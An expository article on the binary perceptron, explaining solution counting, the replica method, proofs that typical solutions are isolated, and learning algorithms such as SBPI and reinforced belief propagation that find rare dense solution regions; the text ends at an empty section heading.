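# Typical solutions and the rare dense regions that learning algorithms find

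## Counting solutions: the perceptron, the flat measure and the posterior

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that give the right output on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and the choice among them matters because two networks that agree on every training example may disagree on new ones. Since the 1980s, statistical physicists have studied how many such settings exist and how they lie relative to one another, using mathematics they first developed for disordered magnets. Much of this work concerns the binary perceptron, a network of a single neuron that is simple enough for detailed calculation. Almost every setting of its weights that fits the data is far from any other that does, so it is puzzling that fast learning algorithms find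 settings in rare regions where many lie close together. These two facts are also used to argue that, in deep learning, Bayesian theories of learning describe the wrong networks.

### The binary perceptron

The perceptron goes back to Frank Rosenblatt, who proposed it in 1958 as a model of one neuron. It receives $N$ numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the binary version every weight is itself either +1 or −1, so there are $2^N$ possible settings, which one can picture as the corners of an $N$-dimensional cube. The training data consist of $P$ input patterns $\xi^\mu$, each with a label $y^\mu$ of +1 or −1. A solution is a setting $W$ of the weights that classifies every training pattern correctly:

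$$y^\mu \,(W \cdot \xi^\mu) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu = 1, \dots, P.$$

An example with three weights, each +1 or −1, shows how patterns rule out solutions. Suppose the pattern (+1, +1, −1) has label +1. Of the eight possible weight settings, four give the required positive sum: (+,+,−), (+,+,+), (+,−,−) and (−,+,−). If a second pattern, (+1, −1, +1), has label −1, only (+,+,−) and (−,+,−) classify both patterns correctly. These two solutions are neighbours because their Hamming distance, the number of weights in which they differ, is 1. Geometrically, the eight settings are the corners of a cube, and each pattern defines a plane through the cube's centre and eliminates the corners on the wrong side.

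The key parameter for large networks is the constraint density $\alpha = P/N$, the number of patterns per weight. Most of the theory describes the proportional limit, in which patterns and weights both grow without bound while $\alpha$ stays fixed, and its results hold with probability approaching 1 in that limit. The asymmetric perceptron has a one-sided constraint, which can also require each pattern to lie on the correct side by at least some margin $\kappa$. The symmetric perceptron instead uses a two-sided band, so that $W \cdot \xi^\mu$ must lie close enough to zero. The symmetric version is less natural as a classifier but much easier to analyse, because flipping the sign of every weight in a solution gives another solution.

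### Random labels and the capacity

In the storage setting, a fair coin toss determines each label, independently of its pattern. There is no rule to discover, so the neuron can only memorise, and the natural question is how many patterns it can store.

A first estimate takes one line. Any particular setting of the weights classifies a random pattern correctly with probability 1/2, hence all $P$ of them with probability $2^{-P}$, and there are $2^N$ settings to try. The average number of solutions is therefore $2^{N-P} = 2^{(1-\alpha)N}$, which drops below one at $\alpha = 1$. The true capacity, the density above which random patterns almost surely admit no solution, is lower: about 0.833. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the average number of solutions for a thousand weights is still $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, although at that density a large perceptron almost surely has no solution at all. The average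 comes from a tiny minority of lucky datasets with an enormous number of solutions each. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that this mismatch should persist at every density: the number of solutions for an ordinary dataset is exponentially smaller than the average. ("Ising perceptron" is the mathematicians' name for the same model.)

So the quantity to compute is the typical number of solutions, and for that one averages its logarithm, which keeps the lucky minority from swamping everything else. Physicists do this with the replica method. Write $Z$ for the number of solutions. The average of $\log Z$ is hard to compute directly, but it follows from the averages of the powers $Z^n$ through the identity

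$$\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{1}{n} \log \mathbb{E}\, Z^n.$$

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ counts the ways of choosing $n$ solutions of the same dataset, called "replicas", and its average can be calculated from how strongly the replicas overlap. Physicists then assume a form for those overlaps (in the simplest case, the same value for every pair), treat $n$ as a real number and let it shrink to zero. This is not a proof. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) explain in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* that the procedure extends a formula for integers to real $n$ and swaps the order of two limits, and that the simplest assumption about the overlaps turned out to be inconsistent for the magnets that inspired the method. Giorgio Parisi found the right form for those magnets, and mathematicians confirmed it many years later.

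Later proofs have largely supported the method's predictions for the perceptron. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the method in 1989 to predict the capacity. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and Huang proved that it is at most that value, but each proof assumed a numerical condition for which the only evidence came from ordinary computer arithmetic. The best upper bound Huang reports without such a condition is 0.847. In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, Shmalo (2026) claims a computer-assisted verification of both conditions and gives the capacity as 0.83307860. Shmalo warns that the result still awaits peer review and independent reproduction, although Gong and Li (2026) already treat the capacity as established in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. The prediction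 comes from a formula for the typical logarithm of the number of solutions, which has been partially proved. Michel Talagrand verified the formula at small densities, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues extended his work to more general constraints in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*.

### Labels from a teacher

Memorising coin tosses is a poor picture of learning, and the second standard setting puts a rule behind the data. A hidden perceptron with random weights of its own, the teacher, labels every pattern, and the network under training, the student, sees the patterns and the labels but not the teacher's weights. At least one solution now exists at any density, namely the teacher. One can also ask how well a solution generalises. The probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random pattern depends only on the angle between their weight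 vectors,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\!\left(\frac{W \cdot W^T}{N}\right),$$

where $W^T$ is the teacher. A student that matches the teacher on 90 per cent of the weights has an overlap of 0.8 and still errs on about one new pattern in five.

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, place the critical density of this setting at $\alpha = 1.245$. Exponentially many solutions fit the data below this density, but only the teacher remains above it. The transition cannot come before $\alpha = 1$ because the teacher consists of $N$ unknown binary choices and each label gives at most one bit of information about them. At the transition, the error of an ordinary solution drops abruptly to zero, which *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares to a first-order phase transition in solid-state physics.

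The results for this setting are more rigorous than those for the other. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formula is correct for a wide class of teacher-student problems, including this one. They evaluated the formula numerically and found a transition at about 1.249, slightly above the 1.245 of Baldassi and colleagues, but did not formally bound the numerical error. Their theorem establishes only almost exact recovery, meaning that above the transition a random solution agrees with the teacher on all but a vanishing fraction of the weights.

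### The flat measure is a posterior

Calling a solution "ordinary" or "typical" requires a rule for picking solutions. Physicists start from the Gibbs measure, which gives a setting $W$ with $E(W)$ training errors a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E(W)}$, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At high temperature, errors lower the probability only slightly, so the measure spreads over bad settings as well as good ones. If solutions exist, the probability of every setting with an error goes to zero as the temperature falls to zero. The limit is the flat measure, under which each of the $Z$ solutions has probability $1/Z$. A typical solution has the properties that almost all solutions share under this measure.

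Statisticians arrive at the same object by another road. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability $P_0(W)$ for each setting of the weights, multiplies it by the likelihood, meaning the probability that a perceptron with those weights would have produced the observed labels, and rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, which Barbier and colleagues write in general form as

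$$P(W \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P_0(W)\,\prod_{\mu} P(y^\mu \mid W, \xi^\mu)}{\sum_{W'} P_0(W')\,\prod_{\mu} P(y^\mu \mid W', \xi^\mu)}.$$

Suppose the prior is uniform, so that $P_0(W) = 2^{-N}$ for every $W$, and the labels carry no noise. Each factor in the product is then 1 if $W$ classifies the pattern correctly and 0 if it does not. The numerator is therefore $2^{-N}$ if $W$ is a solution and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is $2^{-N} Z$. Their ratio, the posterior, is $1/Z$ for each solution and 0 for every other $W$, which is exactly the flat measure for any $N$.

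The identity depends on both assumptions. If the prior favours some weights, the measure favours them too. If the teacher's labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the posterior becomes a Gibbs measure at a temperature above zero, with $\beta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$; one per cent of wrong labels corresponds to $\beta \approx 4.6$. In the storage setting the algebra is the same, but the Bayesian interpretation is weaker, because no hidden perceptron produced the labels and so there are no teacher weights to infer.

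### What a uniform draw finds

In a space of $2^N$ settings, a modest difference between the logarithms of two counts can mean a huge difference between the counts themselves. Take $N = 1000$ and suppose that the solutions fall into two classes, a larger one with $e^{0.3N} = e^{300}$ members and a smaller one with $e^{0.2N} = e^{200}$. A uniform draw lands in the smaller class with probability of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so even a billion draws per second for the age of the universe would almost certainly miss it. An average under the flat measure is therefore effectively an average over the larger class, unless the quantity being averaged is exponentially large on the smaller one. Yet the smaller class still has about $7 \times 10^{86}$ members, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

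A learning procedure may still find solutions that are rare under the flat measure, because that measure counts solutions and doesn't determine where a search ends. For example, a procedure might start with all weights at +1 and return the solution nearest to that corner, however many solutions lie elsewhere. Once we specify how an algorithm chooses its starting point and makes its random choices, it induces its own probability distribution over solutions, and whether that distribution resembles the flat one has to be established separately. In physics there is often a reason to expect agreement, since thermal fluctuations make a system visit its states in the proportions given by the Gibbs measure. That reason doesn't apply to a learning algorithm that stops at the first solution it finds.

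Algorithms can also fail to find the solution on which the posterior concentrates. In the teacher-student setting, at densities between about 1.249 and 1.493, practically all the posterior probability is on the teacher or on solutions that differ from it in a vanishing fraction of weights. Generalized approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of every weight, still fails to recover the teacher in this range, and Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds.

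### The argument from the perceptron to deep learning

Baldassi and colleagues concluded from their calculations and experiments that the equilibrium analysis, which uses the flat measure, is "effectively blind to the solutions found by the heuristic algorithms." Because the flat measure is also a posterior, one might extend this conclusion to posterior asymptotics, the formulas for where the Bayesian posterior concentrates as the data accumulate and the network stays the same. The best-known such theory for neural networks is singular learning theory, in which the learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. In discussions of deep learning, the theory is usually meant to describe the outcome of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which improves the weights in small steps computed on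 random subsets of the data. The extended argument has the following steps.

1. Almost all solutions are isolated: to get from one to any other, one must change at least some fixed fraction of the $N$ weights.
2. Efficient algorithms do not return isolated solutions.
3. They return members of rare dense regions, where a solution has exponentially many others nearby.
4. The posterior describes typical solutions.
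5. SGD on neural networks is relevantly similar to these algorithms on the perceptron.

Therefore posterior asymptotics misdescribes the networks that SGD produces.

The first three premises are claims about one neuron with binary weights. Premise 1 concerns the solutions themselves and doesn't depend on any learning algorithm; Gong and Li offer a proof of it. Premises 2 and 3 concern what particular procedures do, and 3 claims more than 2, since a solution can have a neighbour without having exponentially many. Premise 4 concerns the Bayesian posterior. For the perceptron, it rests on exponential dominance and on the posterior being identical to the flat measure, but the conclusion applies it to a theory about other networks in a different limit.

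Premise 5 requires the largest extrapolation, from binary weights to continuous ones, from one neuron to many layers, and from a few special-purpose algorithms to SGD. Baldassi and colleagues addressed part of this gap by training multilayer networks with binary weights on images of handwritten digits. They again found solutions inside large connected clusters, though they used an extension of one of their perceptron algorithms, not SGD. How much similarity counts as "relevant" depends on the conclusion, which requires trained networks to differ from draws from their own posterior in the properties that posterior asymptotics predicts.

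## Why almost every solution is isolated

The claim that almost every solution is isolated grew out of a slightly weaker prediction. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard concluded from a replica calculation that, at every density below the capacity, typical solutions lie in clusters of $2^{o(N)}$ solutions, where $o(N)$ grows more slowly than $N$. They also concluded that the distance between different clusters is proportional to $N$. Such a cluster is tiny compared with the whole solution set but can still contain many solutions. With a million weights, for example, a cluster of $2^{\sqrt N}$ solutions would have $2^{1000}$ members. Strong freezing is the stronger claim that every other solution differs from a typical solution in at least some fixed fraction of the $N$ weights.

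Two replica calculations by Haiping Huang and coauthors (a different Huang from the one who proved the capacity bound) led to the sharper claim. In *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013) counted pairs of solutions at each distance. Two solutions drawn at random are far apart, differing in about 22 per cent of the weights at a density of 0.82. At very short distances there are exponentially fewer pairs than solutions, so most solutions have no other solution that close. For densities below 0.5, this empty zone extends to a distance of roughly a thousandth of the weights, or less.

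A count of pairs can still mislead, because a crowded minority of solutions may supply most of the pairs. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, therefore drew one solution uniformly at random and counted the solutions around it. They predicted that about $e^{NV(d)}$ solutions lie at distance $dN$ from a typical solution. At $d = 0$, $V$ is zero because the only solution there is the starting one. Just above zero, the slope of $V$ behaves like $-C\alpha/\sqrt d$, with $C$ positive, so $V$ becomes negative at any positive density. There are no solutions at distances where $V$ is negative. $V$ returns to zero at some positive $d$, which grows with the density. Like other replica results, these predictions have not been proved by the calculation that produced them.

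### The neighbours of the teacher

In the teacher-student setting one can see the same effect with an elementary calculation. Let the entries of the patterns be independent Gaussian numbers, for which the angle formula for the error of a student is exact, and ask how many other solutions lie at distance $dN$ from the teacher. A candidate that differs from the teacher in $dN$ weights makes an angle $\theta$ with it, where $\cos\theta = 1 - 2d$. It disagrees with the teacher on a random pattern with probability $\theta/\pi$, so it fits all $\alpha N$ labels with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^{\alpha N}$. The number of candidates is about $e^{NH(d)}$, where $H(d) = -d\ln d - (1-d)\ln(1-d)$ is the entropy. Multiplying the two gives, up to factors that matter little for large $N$,

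$$\mathbb{E}[\text{solutions at distance } dN] \approx \exp\Big\{N\big[H(d) + \alpha \ln(1 - \theta/\pi)\big]\Big\}.$$

If the bracket is negative, the expected number shrinks exponentially with $N$. At a density of 0.4 it takes these values:

| $d$ | $H(d)$, from the candidates | $\alpha\ln(1-\theta/\pi)$, from the labels | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001021 | −0.002555 | −0.001534 |
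| 0.001 | 0.007907 | −0.008136 | −0.000229 |
| 0.0011 | 0.008593 | −0.008538 | +0.000055 |
| 0.01 | 0.056002 | −0.026357 | +0.029645 |

With a million weights, about $10^{442}$ settings differ from the teacher in exactly 100 weights. Each fits the 400,000 labels with a probability of about $10^{-1109}$, so the expected number of solutions at this distance is about $10^{-667}$. The probability that at least one solution exists can't exceed the expected number, so the teacher almost certainly has no other solution within 1,000 flips. The bracket turns positive just below $d = 0.0011$. Beyond that point, the calculation no longer rules out solutions, but it doesn't prove they exist, since a few rare datasets with many solutions could account for the whole average.

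At short distances, the labels' contribution to the bracket outweighs the candidates' because it is of order $\sqrt d$. Flipping $dN$ weights changes the sum $W \cdot \xi$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{dN}$, while the sum itself is typically of order $\sqrt N$. The flips can therefore reverse the output only for patterns whose sum was within about $\sqrt{dN}$ of zero, which is a fraction of order $\sqrt d$ of all patterns. For small $d$, the labels contribute about $-(2\alpha/\pi)\sqrt d$ to the bracket and the candidates only about $d\ln(1/d) + d$. As $d$ shrinks, the second quantity becomes negligible beside the first at any positive density. The density affects only how far the empty zone extends, which is about $0.00003N$ at a density of 0.1 and about $0.008N$ at 0.8.

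Because these fractions are so small, isolation appears only in large networks. With a thousand weights and a density of 0.4, on average 0.3 other solutions lie one flip from the teacher and about five lie two flips away. With ten thousand weights, the expected number at one flip falls to $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Huang and colleagues also note that solutions may not be strictly isolated at finite $N$, and suggest that this is why some local searches succeed on small or lightly constrained problems.

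### From the teacher to a typical solution

When a teacher produces the labels, the calculation already covers typical solutions. Given the data, the posterior is the flat measure over solutions, so every solution is equally likely to have been the teacher. The probability that the teacher is isolated therefore equals the expected fraction of solutions that are isolated.

With coin-toss labels there is no teacher, but one can plant a solution by choosing a weight setting at random and then drawing patterns and labels at random from those it fits. The planted solution is isolated for the same reason as the teacher. But planting also favors datasets with many solutions, because they can arise in more ways. It multiplies the probability of a dataset with $Z$ solutions by $Z/\mathbb{E}Z$.

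Suppose the planted solution has a close neighbour with probability at most $e^{-c\sqrt N}$, with $c>0$. Applying this bound to a typical solution of an ordinary dataset requires undoing the change in probabilities, which multiplies the bound by about $\mathbb{E}Z/Z$. The product still goes to zero if $Z$ is usually within a polynomial factor of its average, but if $Z$ is usually smaller than its average by a factor of $e^{bN}$, with $b>0$, the product grows without limit and the bound is useless. Researchers expect the second case to hold for the asymmetric perceptron at every density.

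A simple test can distinguish planted datasets from those with coin-toss labels. Gong and Li point out that planting tilts every pattern, once multiplied by its label, slightly towards the planted solution. The tilt is undetectable in one pattern but accumulates in the sum of all of them. At a density of 0.4 and zero margin, the squared length of that sum is about 25 per cent greater with a planted solution than with coin-toss labels, a difference much larger than the chance fluctuations in a large network.

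### Proofs for the symmetric perceptron

In the symmetric perceptron, where $-W$ is a solution whenever $W$ is, the tilt disappears and $Z$ stays close to its average. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, used this to give the first proof of strong freezing for the model. ("1-RSB" is short for one-step replica symmetry breaking, the physicists' name for a solution space split into clusters.)

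Perkins and Xu add the constraints one at a time and track how many solutions survive. On average, each new constraint keeps a fixed fraction $p$ of them, where $p$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls inside the band. Two random solutions differ in nearly half of their weights, so whether one survives is nearly independent of whether the other does. The surviving fraction therefore deviates from $p$ by only about $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. Over $\alpha N$ steps the deviations largely cancel, and $\log Z$ ends up within order $\log N$ of the logarithm of its average. That is close enough to extend the isolation result from the planted solution to a typical one. The proof assumes that a certain explicit function has only one turning point in a given range, which Perkins and Xu supported with plots but did not prove.

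In the same month, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved strong freezing without unproved assumptions. They also found how $Z$ fluctuates below the capacity, where $\log(Z/\mathbb{E}Z)$ approaches a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance do not grow with $N$. To show this, they traced these fluctuations to an explicit statistic of the patterns, a weighted sum of products of entries taken around closed loops in the data matrix. Once the effect of this statistic is divided out, $Z/\mathbb{E}Z$ tends to 1.

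Their formula shows that the number of solutions in the symmetric model is usually comparable to its average. For a band that permits sums up to $\sqrt N$ in absolute value, the capacity is about 1.816. At a density of 1, the number of solutions lies between 0.70 and 1.30 times its average for about two-thirds of large datasets. An event's probability therefore vanishes in the planted model exactly when it vanishes in the original one. It follows immediately that a typical solution is isolated.

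### The proof for the asymmetric perceptron

Neither method works for the original, one-sided perceptron that Krauth and Mézard studied, as Perkins and Xu had anticipated. Strong freezing in that model remained unproved until October 2026, when a preprint by Gong and Li proved it at every positive density and every margin, and for the symmetric model as well. Their proof does not use the comparison with a planted model.

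Their starting point is the expected fraction of solutions that have another solution within $r$ flips. It is at most the sum, over all pairs of settings $W$ and $W'$ within that distance, of the expected value of

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{W \text{ and } W' \text{ are both solutions}\}}{Z},$$

where the numerator is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The obstacle is the $Z$ in the denominator, because the same constraints determine both $Z$ and whether $W$ and $W'$ survive.

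To separate them, Gong and Li first make the number of constraints random, with a Poisson distribution of mean $\alpha N$. A constraint's type is the set of weight settings it permits. The numbers of constraints of the different types are then independent, whereas with a fixed total, more constraints of one type would leave room for fewer of the others. $W$ is a solution exactly when no constraint of a type that excludes $W$ has occurred, so knowing that $W$ is a solution gives no information about how many constraints there are of each type that permits $W$.

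Now suppose that $W$ is a solution, and consider adding constraints of the types that permit it. Every addition can only remove solutions. It makes it less likely that $W'$ survives, and it makes $1/Z$ larger or leaves it alone. The FKG inequality, a standard result about independent variables, states that two quantities that respond in opposite directions in this way cannot be positively correlated. The expected value of their product is therefore at most the product of their expected values. The survival of $W'$ now enters as a separate factor that one can calculate exactly. When one sums over pairs, the terms that contain $1/Z$ add up to at most 1, so the proof needs no information about how $Z$ fluctuates. Going back from a Poisson number of constraints to a fixed one costs a factor of at most $3\sqrt{\alpha N}$, and the result is

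$$\mathbb{E}[\text{non-isolated fraction}] \le 3\sqrt{\alpha N}\, \max_W \sum_{W'} e^{-\alpha N \Delta(W, W')/2},$$

where the sum runs over the settings within $r$ flips of $W$, and $\Delta(W,W')$ is the probability that a single random constraint permits exactly one of the two.

The rest of the argument resembles the calculation for the teacher. If $W$ and $W'$ differ in $k$ weights, $\Delta$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{k/N}$, so each candidate contributes at most $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$. When $k/N$ is small, this bound multiplied by the number of candidates is still small. For Gaussian patterns and zero margin, $\Delta$ is exactly $\theta/\pi$. At a density of 0.4, the inequality guarantees isolation out to about $0.00017N$, or 170 flips in a million weights. The teacher calculation gave $0.0011N$ because its exponent is about twice as large.

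The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-c\sqrt N}$, at most a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have another solution within $\delta N$ flips. The positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ depend on the density, the type of constraint and the distribution of the patterns, but not on $N$. Gong and Li explain why the fraction probably doesn't fall exponentially in $N$ itself. A solution satisfies most of its constraints with room to spare, but order $\sqrt N$ of them are so close to the boundary that a single flip could break them. Each of these stays satisfied after a given flip with some fixed probability, so they all stay satisfied with a probability of roughly $e^{-c\sqrt N}$. About that fraction of solutions should therefore have a neighbour one flip away.

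Solutions with exponentially many others within $\delta N$ flips are rarer still, making up an exponentially small fraction of the total. By the same argument, all but an exponentially small fraction of solutions have no other solution at distances between any small fixed fraction of the weights and $\delta N$. Exponentially many neighbours can't all be closer than that, because a ball of small enough radius doesn't contain enough weight settings. This puts an upper bound on the size of any dense regions but doesn't show that they exist.

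Gong and Li say that OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 proposed the Poisson step and that they checked all the mathematics themselves. The proof is short and uses standard tools, so it is easier for others to check than the capacity proofs, which have numerical conditions.

### What isolation depends on

Other random constraint problems do not freeze in this way. In random $k$-satisfiability, $N$ variables are each true or false, and every constraint involves only $k$ of them and rules out one combination of their values. With three variables per constraint and one constraint per variable, about 5 per cent of the variables appear in no constraint. Flipping any of these variables turns one solution into another, so successive single flips connect every solution to at least $2^{0.05N}$ others. With more constraints per variable, the fraction of unconstrained variables is smaller but never zero.

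Such sparse problems freeze only partially, and only above a positive density. At low densities the solutions are well connected. At higher densities they break up into exponentially many distant clusters. As the density rises further, a fixed fraction of the variables in a typical cluster take the same value in all its solutions, while the others can still change. Zdeborová and Mézard defined "locked" problems so that changing any one variable of a satisfied constraint violates it. Even these problems should have isolated solutions only above some positive density. Below it, neighbouring solutions should differ in a number of variables that grows like $\log N$.

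The perceptron differs from sparse problems because its constraints are dense. Every pattern involves every weight, so flipping one weight disturbs all $\alpha N$ constraints, including the roughly $\sqrt N$ that are already nearly violated. In a sparse problem, a flip disturbs only the few constraints that contain the flipped variable.

Gong and Li's proof also requires discrete weights. If the weights were continuous, slightly changing a solution with some slack on every pattern would give another solution arbitrarily close to it. The constraint must have a boundary with permitted sums on one side and forbidden sums on the other, as both a one-sided threshold and a two-sided band do. The entries of the patterns must be independent, with mean zero and the same variance. Coin flips and Gaussian numbers qualify, but images with correlated pixels do not. The proof does not require symmetry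 or any knowledge of the capacity.

Researchers had come to associate clustering and freezing with computational difficulty in sparse problems. Perkins and Xu note that in several of these problems, the known efficient algorithms stop working at roughly the density where the solutions break into clusters. By that reasoning, a perceptron that is completely frozen at every positive density should be hard to train at every positive density. Huang and Kabashima drew this conclusion, predicting that a search that flips a few weights at a time would get stuck at settings with a few errors left, and that reaching any fixed density would take time exponential in $N$. Yet by 2006 Braunstein and Zecchina had already reported a simple message-passing algorithm that finds solutions at positive densities.

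## What efficient algorithms return

Huang and Kabashima's prediction of exponentially long training does hold for Monte Carlo search, an important family of methods. The search starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes to flip one of them. It accepts the flip if the number of training errors does not rise, and with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta E}$ if the flip adds $\Delta E$ errors. Simulated annealing is the same search with a temperature that falls slowly to zero. These rules obey detailed balance, which means that under the Gibbs measure the search moves from any setting $W$ to any other setting $W'$ as often as it moves back. Given enough time, it visits settings in the proportions of the Gibbs measure, so at very low temperature it would mostly visit typical solutions. In the perceptron it rarely reaches them, because exponentially many settings have a few errors that no single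 flip can reduce. In simulations that Baldassi and colleagues published in 2015, simulated annealing often got stuck at such settings, even at low densities and with extremely slow cooling.

The same paper lists four other algorithms that appear to solve the storage problem at positive densities in less than exponential time. The capacity is 0.833. Reinforced max-sum reaches a density of about 0.75, reinforced belief propagation about 0.74, and two simpler algorithms, SBPI and CP+R, about 0.69. Their running times grow almost linearly with input size. When a teacher provides the labels, all four work well except at densities between roughly 1 and 1.5. This evidence comes from simulations, in which an algorithm's limit is the highest density at which it finds solutions within a set number of steps. None of the four obeys detailed balance, so nothing in their design makes them sample from the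 flat measure.

### A hidden integer behind each weight

SBPI, short for "stochastic belief-propagation-inspired", is simple enough to run by hand. Baldassi, Braunstein and colleagues designed it as a model of how a neuron with two-state synapses might learn, and described it in *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007). Behind each weight $W_i$ the algorithm keeps an odd integer $h_i$, and the weight is the sign of that integer. Multiply every pattern by its label, so that the required sum is always positive, and let $N$ be odd, so that the sum is never zero. At each step the algorithm picks a training pattern $x$ at random, computes $I = \sum_i W_i x_i$ and does one of three things:

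- If $I \ge 3$, the output is correct and no single flip could make it wrong. The algorithm changes nothing.
- If $I \le -1$, the output is wrong. The algorithm adds $2x_i$ to every $h_i$, and a weight flips only if its hidden integer crosses zero.
- If $I = 1$, the output is barely correct. With probability $p_s$, the algorithm adds $2x_i$ to $h_i$ for those weights that agree with $x_i$. Their hidden integers move away from zero, so no weight changes, but the weights that produced the correct answer become harder to flip.

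Here is the same pattern presented twice to a perceptron with five weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern times label | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Hidden integers at the start | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| After the update for a wrong output | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| After the update for a barely correct output | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

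The first update flips weights 2 and 5, which is just enough to correct the output. The second pushes the hidden integers of weights 1, 2 and 5 one step further from zero without flipping any weights, so each of these three now needs one more update in the opposite direction before it flips.

Without the rule for barely correct patterns, the time to a solution grew exponentially with $N$ at every density that Baldassi and colleagues tested in 2007. When they always applied the rule, at a density of 0.3, the number of presentations needed per pattern grew only like $(\log N)^{1.5}$. A perceptron with 128,001 weights learned 38,400 patterns after about 35 presentations of each. Always applying the rule fails at densities much above 0.3. Applying it with a probability of about 0.3 raises the limit to about 0.65 but slows learning. Restricting the hidden integers to a range of order $\sqrt N$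 raises the limit to almost 0.7, perhaps because some integers otherwise drift so far from zero that their weights can no longer flip when necessary. Near this upper limit, the number of presentations per pattern grows roughly like $0.002N$.

Variants of the rule work too. Carlo Baldassi's *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses* (2012) counts a pattern as barely correct if its sum is positive but no larger than an adjustable threshold. CP+R replaces the rule with random reinforcement, which ignores the labels and has a rate the user must tune.

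A typical solution is isolated because some patterns have sums close to the threshold. *Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (Bi and Zhou, 2019) describes SBPI's extra rule as a way to move sums further from the threshold. If that is how the rule works, it directly counteracts isolation.

### Reinforced message passing

Belief propagation estimates, for each weight, the fraction of solutions in which that weight is +1. For each pattern and each weight, it computes how much the pattern's label raises or lowers the odds that the weight is +1, given the current odds for the other weights. It then combines these contributions into new odds and repeats. For random patterns below the capacity, physicists believe that the estimates become exact as $N$ grows.

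These fractions describe the flat measure, but they do not amount to a solution. If solutions are scattered across the cube, giving every weight its more common value mixes many of them together, and the mixture may misclassify some patterns. Reinforcement turns the estimates into a search. Let $h_i^t$ now be the estimated preference of weight $i$ at step $t$, positive if +1 is more likely. In the version that Bi and Zhou used, the next preference is

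$$h_i^{t+1} = p(t)\,h_i^t + (\text{new estimate from the patterns}),$$

where $p(t)$ is 1 with probability $1-\gamma^t$ and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this feedback occurs with a probability of about 10 per cent at step 10, 63 per cent at step 100 and 99 per cent at step 500. The algorithm thus begins as ordinary belief propagation. As the feedback becomes more frequent, small preferences reinforce themselves and one another until every weight has settled on a value. Reinforced max-sum does the same with a zero-temperature version of the messages.

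The procedure begins with averages under the flat measure, but the feedback can lead it to a solution that is extremely rare under that measure. Bi and Zhou studied a perceptron with inputs and weights of 0 and 1 instead of ±1, and report that SBPI and reinforced belief propagation usually end in the dense region. They compared the two algorithms with decimation, which repeatedly fixes the weight most strongly biased toward one value and then recomputes the rest. Both algorithms spent most of their steps on the weights that decimation fixes last. Bi and Zhou suggest that these weights are difficult because their values depend strongly on one another.

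### Algorithms with proofs

Proofs cover much lower densities. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two guarantees for the asymmetric perceptron. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that their multistage majority algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1 at zero margin and densities below 0.005. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) extended the range to 0.1 using methods from discrepancy theory, which studies how to choose signs so that many signed sums stay small at once.

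Kim and Roche's algorithm is based on a majority vote. One could multiply each pattern by its label, then set each weight to the sign that most patterns have at that position. Each pattern then slightly influences every weight, and these influences add up over the $N$ weights. For Gaussian patterns, the average sum is $\sqrt{2/(\pi\alpha)}$ times its standard deviation. At a density of $\alpha = 0.1$, this ratio is about 2.5, so a single vote misclassifies about 0.6 per cent of the patterns, which is a large number of errors in a large network.

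Kim and Roche therefore take the vote in stages. A vote among all the patterns sets a first block of weights. The algorithm then selects the patterns with the lowest partial sums, and a vote among only these sets the next block. This repeats until no pattern has a partial sum that is too low. At a density of 0.005, the ratio is about 11 and a single vote misclassifies a given pattern with probability roughly $10^{-29}$, so the later stages hardly matter for any network that one could build. They do matter for the theorem, which concerns the limit of infinite $N$.

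Training is therefore provably easy at densities up to 0.1 and easy in simulations up to about 0.75, even though almost all solutions in this range are isolated. Either the algorithms can find isolated solutions, contrary to the prediction that this is hard, or they find the rare solutions that are not isolated.

### The surroundings of a returned solution

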